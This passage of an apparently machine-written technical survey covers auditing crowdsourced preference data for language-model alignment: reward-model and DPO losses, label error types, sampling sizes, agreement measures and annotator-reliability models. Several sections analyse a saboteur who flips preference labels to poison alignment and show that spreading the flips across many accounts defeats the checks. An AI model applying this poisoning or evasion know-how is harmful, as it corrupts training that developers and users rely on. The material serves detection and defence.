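# Auditing Crowdsourced Preference Data: Checks, Costs and Detection Power

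## Preference data and what can be wrong with it

Preference data are records of people choosing between two answers that a language model has given to the same request. Developers use them late in training, once the model can write fluent text, to make its answers more helpful or less harmful. This stage is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many of the people choosing are crowdworkers, whom the developer hires through an online marketplace or a labelling firm and rarely meets. Some of their choices are careless or biased, and a few may be malicious, but standard training gives every choice the same weight. In an audit, the dataset holder tries to find the bad choices and limit the harm they do.

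Preference data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. Public datasets contain tens of thousands of these pairs.

### How annotators produce the labels

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic built one widely used dataset, Anthropic-HH. Most of the workers came from MTurk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They chatted with a model about anything they liked, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. For the harmlessness half of the data, workers instead tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. An auditor therefore has to know which instructions a worker was given before calling a label wrong.

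About 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic chose which workers to keep mainly by how well they wrote, which is easy to judge, and did not filter them by label quality. When it later compared the workers' choices with its own researchers', the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

Other developers have monitored labeling more closely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test to label data for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Each contractor ranked four to nine responses at a time, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs, so one careless ranking can spoil dozens of labels. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

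For the newer dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five independent judgements of every pair, each on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction and with a sentence or two of justification. They kept the three judgements closest to each other and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. Agreement in the resulting data is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), partly because the filter removes sincere disagreement as well as careless answers. Human labels remain worth this effort because a computer can check a sum, and often a program, but not whether a story is engaging.

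### From a label to a change in the model

In the standard method the developer first trains a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it outputs a single number. Write r(x, y) for the score it gives to response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers y to the other response, z:

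P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For a pair whose label favours y, that means reducing the loss

−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)).

A real pair shows what happens when the label is the wrong way round. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, found it in Anthropic-HH. A user who is looking for things to do on a date likes the idea of board games and asks for other recommendations. One response, call it y, suggests dancing, a hike, the beach or cooking together. The other, z, announces that it is an expert on board games and offers to design one. The label in the dataset favours z. Suppose that a half-trained reward model already scores y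 2 points above z. The slope of the loss gives the force with which each possible label moves that gap:

| Label | Loss | Effect on the 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Favours y (correct) | 0.13 | widens it, with force 0.12 |
| Favours z (reversed) | 2.13 | narrows it, with force 0.88 |

The reversed label produces a gradient about seven times as large as the correct label would. In general, the ratio is e^d for a gap of d points, so a reversed label has the most effect on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

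Correct labels on similar pairs counteract reversed ones. If a share ε of a large group of similar pairs has reversed labels, and the model cannot tell the pairs apart, the loss is lowest where the score gap d satisfies σ(d) = 1 − ε. That gap is about 2.2 points with 10% of labels reversed, 1.1 with 25%, and zero only with 50%. Scattered errors therefore shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores without reversing them. If the same number of errors is concentrated in one type of pair, they can outnumber the correct labels there, and the model then learns the opposite of what people want.

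Once the reward model is trained, it scores the language model's responses. Further training adjusts the language model to score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The language model therefore learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model's own probabilities can take the place of the score. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π_ref(y|x) the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The score becomes β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], where β controls how tightly training holds the model to its starting point, and the loss becomes

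−log σ(β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − β log[π(z|x) / π_ref(z|x)]).

Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, and the step is larger the more the model's current ranking contradicts the label. With the reversed label from the dating example, DPO makes the list of activities less likely and the board-game pitch more likely, and the steps are largest if the model had ranked the two responses correctly.

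### Four kinds of suspect label

The date question also helps distinguish the ways a label can be wrong. The simplest is an honest mistake. The annotator means to choose the list of activities but clicks on the board-game pitch, or skims both responses and misses what the user asked for. An expert who reads the pair carefully will see the mistake at once, so one expert verdict is enough to identify it.

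Now suppose that both responses list the same four activities, one in three lines and the other in five padded paragraphs, and that the annotator picks the long one because it looks like more work. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines this length bias as a preference for longer responses regardless of quality, and pairs it with sycophancy bias, a preference for responses that flatter the user or agree with them. Such errors consistently favor the same kind of response, so the reward model can learn to favor it too. An expert can determine which response in each pair is better, but only if the expert does not share the bias. This can't be taken for granted, since *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking and Blunsom, 2023) found that the assertiveness of a text skewed how many factual errors annotators perceived in it.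 Even a correct expert verdict on a single pair does not reveal the bias, because one wrongly preferred long answer looks just like a slip. The bias becomes visible only when the error recurs with the same person or on the same type of pair.

A third annotator compares the list of activities with a reply that first asks about the couple's budget and tastes. Some people want an answer straight away and others would rather be asked, and neither group is mistaken. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many disagreements to causes like this, including response format, personal taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. An expert can't settle such a pair, because their verdict is just one more preference. In some datasets, an expert verdict would even be out of place. The 3,603 annotators in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), from five countries, were told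 to rank responses by their own preferences and values, so any sincere answer is correct.

Disagreement between annotators can look like a difference in values when it has another cause. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. These annotators are answering different questions, and a clearer instruction would fix that. *Position* also argues that some labels don't reflect a settled preference. This fits the finding in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) that ten people who repeated their comparisons after three days chose the same side only 68% of the time.

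Finally, an annotator may know that the list is better and still choose the board-game pitch, perhaps because he sells board games. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies this type of annotator, who can set the label at will but cannot alter the prompt or the responses. He may need to flip fewer labels than one would expect. An expert verdict can establish that such a label is wrong, but not that the error was deliberate. A cautious saboteur can also flip only close calls, where an expert can establish little because, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) noted, comparisons between similar responses have no unambiguous right answer.

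Yeh and colleagues had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 pairs from Anthropic-HH, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. By majority vote, the rejected response was better in 25% of cases, and both responses were bad in another 25%, so neither choice in a two-way label would be suitable. Where the three disagreed, mislabelling explained only 2% of cases, while subjective questions, different criteria and different thresholds explained 94%. Min and colleagues checked 100 random labels from the same dataset and counted 13 as wrong and 18 as ties. The gap between 25% and 13% is not surprising, because the samples are small and the two teams offered different answer options. An error rate therefore depends on which experts judge the dataset and under what rules, and an auditor should write those rules down before starting.

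### The measures of an audit

An expert verdict is a careful judgement of one pair by someone the auditor trusts, and the audit treats it as correct. A bad label is one that an expert verdict would reverse. (A tie reverses nothing, so under this definition it does not count as bad, though it deserves a separate tally.) Imagine a set of 1,000 labels, 100 of them bad, and a check that flags 150 labels as suspicious:

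| | Bad labels | Good labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | bad labels as a share of all labels | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Detection power | share of the bad labels that the check flags | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| False-alarm rate | share of the good labels that the check flags | 90 / 900 = 10% |
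| Precision | share of the flagged labels that are bad | 60 / 150 = 40% |
| Enrichment | precision divided by the error rate | 40% / 10% = 4 |
| Cost of verification | expert verdicts on everything flagged | 150, or 2.5 per bad label found |

Random inspection would need 10 verdicts for each bad label, four times as many as the check does, so the check has an enrichment of 4. Besides verdicts, the full cost of a check includes any extra answers from annotators and any computation, all covered by one verification budget. When a check targets annotators instead of labels, detection power refers to bad annotators and the false-alarm rate to good ones.

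Precision depends heavily on how many of the labels are bad. In a cleaner set with only 20 bad labels in 1,000, the same check still has 60% power and a 10% false-alarm rate, so it flags 12 bad labels and 98 good ones. Precision drops to 11%, and finding each bad label takes about nine verdicts.

In a real audit, nobody knows the bottom row of the first table, because that would require judging every label. The auditor can instead estimate the error rate from a random sample and the precision from the flagged labels. Detection power is then estimated as the precision times the share of labels flagged, divided by the error rate. In the example, that is 0.40 × 0.15 / 0.10, or 60%.

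A check can have high enrichment but very low power. Among the 100 labels that Min and colleagues' method ranked as most harmful, 47 were wrong, compared with 13 in their random sample of 100, an enrichment of 3.6. Their main experiments used training sets of 15,000 labels. At a 13% error rate, a set of that size would contain 1,950 wrong labels, and 47 is under 3% of them. Such a check saves an expert's time, but correcting only the top-ranked labels would leave most of the errors in the dataset.

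### Finding a bad label and treating it

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data. It divides cleaning into two steps, identifying unreliable labels and then dealing with them.

For the first part, an auditor can choose among several actions:

- Draw labels at random and obtain expert verdicts on them.
- Compare annotators' answers to the same pairs, or one annotator's answers to the same pair on different days.
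- Mix gold questions, which are pairs with known answers, into an annotator's ordinary work.
- Compute for each label an influence score, an estimate of how much giving that pair more weight would change the model's loss on a trusted validation set, and inspect the labels that appear to do the most harm.
- Rank labels by some other sign of trouble, such as a reward model or a language model that favours the rejected response.

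The auditor can delete a suspect pair, flip its label without asking anyone, relabel it using new judgements, or down-weight it in training.

Handling flagged labels well matters as much as finding them. In the example, flipping all 150 flagged labels would correct 60 and make 90 wrong, raising the number of bad labels from 100 to 130. Deleting them would leave 40 bad labels among 850, an error rate of 4.7%, but would also discard 90 good pairs. Expert relabelling would leave 40 bad labels among 1,000 and require 150 verdicts. Flipping without a new judgement reduces the number of bad labels only when more than half of the flagged ones are bad.

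## Inspecting a random sample

The simplest audit is to draw labels at random and ask an expert to judge each pair without seeing the recorded label. Random inspection has an enrichment of 1 by definition, and any other check must beat that to be worth using. The detection power of random inspection equals the share of the dataset that the expert reads. If 13% of 15,000 labels are wrong, an expert who judges 1,000 pairs will find about 130 of the 1,950 bad labels, or 6.7%. That is too few to make random inspection a practical way to clean a dataset, but it is the most reliable way to estimate how many labels are bad.

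### The chance of drawing a bad label

Suppose that a share p of the labels is bad. One random draw misses the bad labels with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

P(at least one bad label among n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a 95% chance of meeting one, set (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

When p is 0.3%, this comes to 998 verdicts. It takes 299 when p is 1% and only 22 when p is 13%.

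The formula allows the same label to be drawn twice, but an auditor would not want to check a label twice. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends the hypergeometric distribution instead, which describes draws without replacement. The difference matters mainly in small batches. If 3 labels in a batch of 1,000 are bad, checking 631 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If 45 in 15,000 are bad, which is the same proportion, the number of checks needed rises to about 965.

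### Sabotage among honest errors

If all the other labels were correct, a thousand expert verdicts would be enough to expose an annotator who has deliberately reversed 0.3% of the labels. But if 13% of labels are wrong anyway, the sample will contain about 130 honest mistakes and three deliberate reversals, and the expert cannot tell them apart. The auditor can only test whether the total number of errors is higher than honest mistakes would explain.

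Let p₀ = 13% be the honest error rate, which the auditor somehow knows, and let the saboteur flip correct labels until the rate reaches p₁ = 13.3%. (If he flipped labels blindly he would put some wrong ones right, and would need to flip about 0.4% of the dataset for the same effect.) The auditor raises the alarm when the error rate in the sample exceeds some threshold c. Honest data should cross the threshold only 5% of the time, which requires

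c = p₀ + 1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Sabotaged data should cross it 80% of the time, which requires

c = p₁ − 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n).

Setting the two expressions equal gives

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

= [1.645 × 0.3363 + 0.842 × 0.3396]² / 0.003² ≈ 78,000.

Halving the rise in the error rate quadruples the number of verdicts needed, because the rise is squared in the denominator. The number also depends on the honest error rate, as the same calculation shows for cleaner datasets.

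| Honest error rate | Verdicts needed to detect a rise of 0.3 points (80% power) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 536 |
| 1% | 7,500 |
| 5% | 33,000 |
| 13% | 78,000 |

If the honest error rate is 13%, a check of 1,000 verdicts would flag a problem 9% of the time with the saboteur at work and 5% of the time without him. For the check to have 80% power, the error rate would have to rise by at least about 2.7 points, to 15.7%.

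The figure of 78,000 is optimistic because it assumes the auditor already knows the honest rate. An auditor who has to estimate that rate from an earlier batch needs about 157,000 verdicts on each batch. The entire training split of Anthropic-HH has 160,800 pairs (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026, *First-Order In-Context Shapley*). Drawing without replacement from a set of that size would cut the 78,000 to about 53,000, which is still a third of the data.

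### Estimating the error rate

The same 1,000 verdicts are plenty for estimating how many labels are wrong, whatever the cause. The estimate is the share p̂ of sampled labels that the expert reverses, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With 130 reversals in 1,000 verdicts, the half-width is 1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87/1,000), or 2.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from 10.9% to 15.1%. The half-width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so 250 verdicts give 4.2 points and 4,000 give 1.0. The size of the dataset has little effect on precision unless the sample is a large part of it.

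This approximation fails when errors are rare. If the expert finds no errors in 100 labels, the approximation gives an interval of zero width at 0%, although a true error rate of 3% would produce such a sample about one time in 20. Klie and colleagues recommend exact intervals, which here extend up to 3.6%.

Dataset builders are seldom this careful. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of publications with human annotation reported an error rate. The median reported rate was 6% and the median sample size was 200, which implies a margin of error of more than 3 percentage points either way. In one project, the builders inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of 6.7%, but the dataset later turned out to contain significantly more errors.

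An auditor who buys labels in batches may only need to decide whether to accept or reject each batch, without estimating its error rate. Klie and colleagues do this with acceptance sampling, a method borrowed from manufacturing. The auditor sets an acceptable and an unacceptable error rate, inspects a sample, and rejects the batch if the sample contains more than a set number of errors. In the sequential version, the expert judges labels one at a time and stops as soon as there is enough evidence to accept or reject the batch. On a sentiment dataset with 2% of its labels wrong, distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 3% rate took 682 verdicts with a single sample and an average of 462 with the sequential version. Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point required at least 992. Preference data has more errors, so the acceptable and unacceptable rates would have to be higher. By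 the formula above, distinguishing a batch with 13% errors from one with 18% takes about 310 verdicts.

### A control group for targeted checks

A random sample also shows whether a more selective check is working. Song and colleagues flagged 8,500 training pairs in Anthropic-HH whose labels clashed with those of similar pairs, and asked a language model to judge which labels were at fault. The model found the flagged label at fault in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% of 1,490 randomly chosen labels, so the flagged group had 2.2 times the random rate (an enrichment of 2.2). Using the same judge for both groups matters because a severe judge will inflate both rates. Ideally, auditors also shuffle the flagged and random pairs together so that the judge cannot guess which were flagged.

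The control group has to be large enough to estimate enrichment precisely. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of graded responses, Song and colleagues confirmed errors in 18 of 70 flagged cases and 4 of 70 randomly chosen unflagged ones. The estimated enrichment is 4.5, about twice that on Anthropic-HH, but its 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 12.6 because the control group contained only four errors. The interval for Anthropic-HH is much narrower, from 1.9 to 2.5.

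Flagged labels cannot be used to estimate the dataset's error rate, because targeted checks flag only labels that look suspicious. An audit therefore needs to inspect some randomly sampled labels, even when nearly all its budget goes to targeted checks.

### Splitting the sample by annotator, topic and date

An overall rate of 13% could mean that everyone makes the occasional slip, or that most annotators are excellent and a few are guessing. In stratified sampling the auditor divides the dataset into groups, or strata, draws a random sample from each, and combines the results in proportion to the size of the groups:

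p̂ = W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂ + …,

where W is a group's share of the dataset and p̂ its estimated error rate.

Stratifying the sample makes the combined estimate only slightly more precise. If half the dataset has a 5% error rate and the other half 21%, stratifying 1,000 verdicts narrows the margin of error from 2.1 points to 2.0. The benefit is a separate error rate for each group, but estimating these rates precisely takes many verdicts. Dividing 1,000 verdicts equally among 20 annotators leaves 50 for each, so each annotator's estimated error rate has a margin of about 9 points either way.

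A wide margin of error is tolerable when the flipped labels are concentrated in a few annotators. Suppose 100 annotators each supplied 1% of the labels, and one of them made all the flips that raised the overall error rate from 13% to 13.3%. That annotator's own error rate is then 43%. If the expert judges 35 labels from each annotator and the auditor investigates anyone with 13 or more reversals, the audit has about an 80% chance of catching the saboteur and a 3% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the other 99. It takes 3,500 verdicts instead of 78,000. If the saboteur spreads the same flips over ten accounts, however, each account's error rate rises only to 16%. Testing one account then takes about 825 verdicts, and testing all 100 takes more than 78,000.

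Grouping errors by topic and date can reveal problems that annotator totals hide, such as a subject the workers did not understand or a week when the instructions were unclear. Min and colleagues found 13 wrong labels in a random sample of 100 from their helpfulness data, and 33 in another 100 from the training set of their sycophancy experiment. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 tries. Either the two sets differ in quality or the judges treated them differently, and a single pooled rate would have hidden the gap.

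The auditor does not have to choose all the groupings in advance. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest that draws one sample a day and stores enough about each item to break the results down later by attributes such as country and age of content. It also samples risky items more heavily and corrects for this by weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. The same correction works for preference data. Suppose new annotators supplied 10% of the labels, but half of the expert's verdicts are on their labels. The expert reverses 22% of the new annotators' labels that are checked and 12% of everyone else's. The raw average is 17%, but the weighted estimate is 0.1 × 22% + 0.9 × 12%, or 13%. Every label must have some chance of selection, or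 the estimate won't cover the labels left out.

All of this depends on what the dataset builder recorded. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) could not compare groups of annotators in HelpSteer2 because the public release does not identify the annotators.

### When the experts disagree

The calculations so far assume that the expert is always right, but work on current preference data gives little support for that. Jha studied MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. In 2,885 of these, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The experts picked the opposite winner to the crowd in 9.2% of those 2,885. This is the closest figure to an expert reversal rate for a recent dataset, but it is probably too low for MultiPref as a whole, because comparisons on which everyone has a clear view are easier. The two experts disagreed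 with each other 50.1% of the time, so the rate across all comparisons ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one breaks ties.

Using language models instead of people to inspect the sample does not settle which labels are wrong. Song and colleagues had three models from different companies judge suspicious pairs in the test split of Anthropic-HH, and all three gave the same verdict on only 48% of pairs. The number of confirmed errors varied fivefold with the voting rule, from 191 if one model's vote was enough to 118 if at least two had to agree and 38 if all three did. The three models that Jha tested as judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points, which is a weakness if the purpose is to check the crowd.

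*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists higher noise estimates, 39% for Anthropic-HH and 48% for SHP, another public preference dataset. These figures are hard to interpret as the share of labels an expert would reverse. If 48% of labels were reversed at random, a reward model could learn almost no gap between good and bad responses, only about 0.09 points.

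Even for images, which have clearer right answers than preferences, people disagree about which labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares two independent human relabellings of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One implies that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong and the other 15.7%. They agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. With 50,000 images, sampling error is negligible, so the difference in error rates comes from the judges and their rules.

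An auditor can at least show how much the error rate depends on ties by counting them all as correct and then all as wrong, as Guo does. For the random sample with 13 wrong labels and 18 ties, the error rate ranges from 13% to 31%, before allowing for sampling error.

### Correcting for an expert's mistakes

If the auditor knows how often the expert errs, some of the damage is reversible. Treat the expert as one more check, with detection power r and false-alarm rate f. When the true error rate is p, the measured rate m is

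m = r p + f (1 − p).

If an expert catches 90% of bad labels (r) and wrongly flags 10% of good ones (f), a true error rate of 13% gives a measured rate of 0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.87, or 20.4%. The measured rate is too high because good labels far outnumber bad ones, so more good labels are wrongly flagged than bad labels are missed. Dobi and colleagues point out that this gets worse as violations get rarer. At a true rate of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Missed errors can matter more where bad labels are common. On part of a difficult image benchmark, one annotator's verdicts gave an error rate of 41%, which Guo raised to 57% after accounting for the errors the annotator had missed.

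Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models used as judges:

p = (m − f) / (r − f).

Here the correction gives (0.204 − 0.1)/0.8, or 13%. It also makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by r − f magnifies the sampling error. For 1,000 verdicts, the margin grows from 2.1 points to 3.1, or to 7.4 for an expert with r = 70% and f = 30%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when r − f is small. With the better of these two experts, the number of verdicts needed to find the saboteur rises from 78,000 to about 175,000, more than the number of training pairs in Anthropic-HH.

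These margins still assume that the auditor knows r and f exactly, but in practice the auditor has to estimate them by having a more careful panel judge some of the same pairs. These should preferably be a random subset, since an expert may do well on easy pairs and badly on typical ones. If the panel finds 100 good labels and the expert wrongly reversed 10 of them, the uncertainty in f alone adds about 6 points either way to the corrected error rate, three times the sampling error of the original 1,000 verdicts.

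Another option is to send each pair to three experts and take the majority verdict. If each expert errs 10% of the time and they err independently, the majority errs only 2.8% of the time. The same 1,000 verdicts then cover 333 pairs, and the measured rate is 15.1%, give or take 3.8 points. A single expert judging 1,000 pairs would report 20.4%, give or take 2.5 points. The panel's estimate is less precise but much closer to the true 13%. However, the experts may not err independently. If all three favour longer answers, the majority will share that bias, and a calibration panel with the same bias will confirm their wrong verdicts.

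## Comparing annotators with one another and with themselves

Crowdworkers' answers cost much less than expert verdicts, so an auditor can afford to collect several for the same pair. If the pair has a right answer and two annotators choose different responses, at least one of them is wrong. Even before an expert determines which one, the auditor can identify annotators who disagree with nearly everyone or keep contradicting their own earlier answers.

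### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same response. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs, with one response on the left of the screen and the other on the right:

| | Second annotator picks left | Second annotator picks right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator picks left | 39 | 11 | 50 |
| First annotator picks right | 12 | 38 | 50 |
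| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

They agree on 39 + 38 pairs, or 77%. That sounds better than it is, because two people tossing coins would agree on about half. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

By chance, both would pick left in 0.50 × 0.51 of cases and both would pick right in 0.50 × 0.49, so p_e is 0.50 and kappa is (0.77 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.54. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

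When the software places the two responses in random order, chance agreement is close to one half, so kappa is roughly 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the observed agreement. With this approximation, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and the 63% agreement between Anthropic's workers and its researchers corresponds to about 0.26.

Kappa also depends on how the auditor codes the answers, so two kappas are comparable only if the coding is the same. Suppose the auditor records each choice as "longer" or "shorter" instead of left or right, and both annotators pick the longer response 80% of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, and the same 77% raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.28.

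Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement between answers to the same pair and D_e is the disagreement one would see after pooling all the answers and dealing them out at random. In the example, D_o is 0.23 and D_e is 0.502, so alpha is also 0.54. The advantage of alpha is that it copes with any number of annotators, with gaps where someone skipped a pair, and with graded answers, so that "slightly better" against "much better" counts as a smaller disagreement than a reversal. A weighted kappa treats graded answers in the same way for two annotators.

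An agreement statistic is hard to interpret without knowing what the builder removed before computing it. *Diverging Preferences* reports weighted kappas for two recent preference datasets, 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure includes high-disagreement pairs that the public release leaves out. Neither figure is directly comparable with HelpSteer3-Preference's 0.89, which comes from filtered judgements.

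### What three labels per pair buy

Two honest annotators who each err on 13% of pairs, independently of each other, agree on 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of them, as in the table. Now add a third honest annotator and take the majority. The majority is wrong when at least two of the three are wrong:

3 × 0.13² × 0.87 + 0.13³ = 4.6%.

In a training set of 15,000 pairs, taking the majority of three answers per pair cuts the number of bad labels from 1,950 to about 695. This requires 30,000 extra answers, or 24 for each error removed. A third answer can't change the majority when the first two agree, so the auditor needs one only when they disagree. Collecting it only in those cases reduces the extra answers to about 18,400, or 15 per error removed, and the final labels are just as good.

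An expert could settle the disagreements instead. A second answer, used as a check on the original label, has 87% detection power and a 13% false-alarm rate. It flags 23% of labels, and half of those are bad, an enrichment of 3.8. With 15,000 crowd answers and 3,400 expert verdicts, the auditor would find about 1,700 of the 1,950 bad labels. Random inspection would take about 13,000 expert verdicts to find as many. The auditor would miss the errors where both annotators made the same mistake.

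The gain disappears quickly if one of the three annotators is no good.

| Third annotator | Error rate of the majority |
|---|---|
| Honest, 13% errors | 4.6% |
| Answers at random | 13% |
| Always picks the wrong response | 24% |

Suppose two honest annotators each err 13% of the time and a third labels at random. The majority label is wrong when both honest annotators err, and half the time when only one does, so its error rate is 0.13² + 0.13 × 0.87, or 13%. The dataset holder has paid for three labels, but their majority is no more accurate than one honest annotator's label. If the third annotator instead always gives the wrong label, the majority is wrong whenever at least one honest annotator errs, which happens 1 − 0.87², or 24%, of the time.

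Honest annotators can also make errors on the same pairs. Suppose 80% of pairs are easy, with a 5% error rate, and 20% are hard, with a 45% error rate. The average is still 13%, but the majority of three now errs 9.1% of the time, because annotators are nearly guessing on hard pairs and three near-guesses are little better than one. Two annotators would agree on 82% of these pairs, compared with 77% if errors were evenly spread, so the dataset with higher agreement gains less from extra labels. A shared bias is worse, because majority voting amplifies it. If 60% of annotators prefer a padded answer to a better short one, a majority of three prefers it 65% of the time.

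### Exposing an annotator through their peers

An annotator who clicks at random disagrees with any other annotator on half of all pairs, while honest annotators disagree with each other on 23%. Suppose each annotator shares 50 pairs with honest peers, one peer per pair, and the auditor investigates anyone who disagrees on 19 or more. This check catches a random answerer 97% of the time and wrongly flags an honest annotator 1% of the time. Some payment schemes, known as peer prediction, use similar comparisons to set each annotator's pay.

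The check also has about an 87% chance of catching a saboteur whose flips are all in one account, without any expert verdicts. He is wrong on 43% of his labels, so he disagrees with honest peers on 45% of pairs. If he spreads the same flips over ten accounts, each account disagrees with its peers on 25% of pairs instead of 23%, and each has about a 3% chance of being flagged.

These figures assume that careless annotators answer at random, but real ones often don't. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) looked for datasets that still contained answers from known spammers. Only two met their criteria: DICES-350, a collection of safety ratings with 19 spammers among 123 annotators, and a survey of MTurk workers with 40 spammers among 207. They ranked the annotators with three common filters and removed the lowest-scoring ones. The filters were average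 kappa with everyone else; CrowdTruth, which gives less weight to disagreement on ambiguous items; and MACE, a statistical model in which an annotator either gives the true answer or falls back on a personal habit.

On the survey, no filter separated spammers from honest workers more accurately than removing nobody would have, which is perhaps unsurprising for questions about people's own opinions. On DICES, kappa and MACE beat removing nobody only when they removed less than 10% of annotators, and they did best at 2–4%. Most spammers had a distribution of answers similar to everyone else's. The spammers the filters could detect tended to give the same answer repeatedly, which can earn a good agreement score in a dataset where most answers are "no".

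Shuffling the sides gives preference data some protection against an annotator who always clicks left. That annotator disagrees with peers half the time, just as someone choosing at random would, and counting left clicks reveals the problem sooner than measuring disagreement does. An annotator who always picks the longer response is harder to catch. If the longer response is better in 65% of pairs, this annotator is wrong on only 35% and disagrees with honest peers on 39%.

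### Estimating reliability and labels together

Majority voting gives an annotator who clicks at random the same vote as one who reads carefully. An auditor could weight annotators by their reliability, but measuring reliability requires the correct labels. The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979 as a way to infer patients' true responses from conflicting records, estimates both by repeatedly using its estimate of each to update the other.

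The method is easiest to follow with one accuracy figure per annotator. Three annotators, A, B and C, judge five pairs:

| Pair | A | B | C | Chance that left is better: initial guess | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | left | 100% | 96% |
| 2 | left | left | right | 67% | 85% |
| 3 | right | right | left | 33% | 15% |
| 4 | right | right | right | 0% | 4% |
| 5 | left | right | right | 33% | 26% |

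For each comparison, the initial guess at the probability that left is correct is the share of votes for left. Given those guesses, A's five answers are correct with probabilities 100%, 67%, 67%, 100% and 33%, so A's estimated accuracy is their average, 73%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 67% for C.

The next step recomputes the labels from the accuracies. If left is better in pair 2, then A and B were right and C was wrong, which has probability 0.73 × 0.80 × 0.33 = 0.196. If right is better, then A and B were wrong and C was right, which has probability 0.27 × 0.20 × 0.67 = 0.036. The chance that left is better is therefore 0.196/(0.196 + 0.036), or 85%. The new label probabilities change the accuracies to 77% for A, 87% for B and 59% for C, and the cycle starts again.

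After many rounds, the estimates settle at 100% for B, 80% for A and 60% for C. Five pairs are too few to show that B is always right. The model needs many shared pairs per annotator before its estimates are reliable.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the full model to preference pairs, with ties as a third possible answer. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix, whose entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that j answers k when the true answer is t. Let π_t be the overall share of pairs whose true answer is t, and y_ij the answer that j gave to pair i. The label step is

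γ_i(t) = π_t ∏_j C_j(t, y_ij) / Σ_s π_s ∏_j C_j(s, y_ij),

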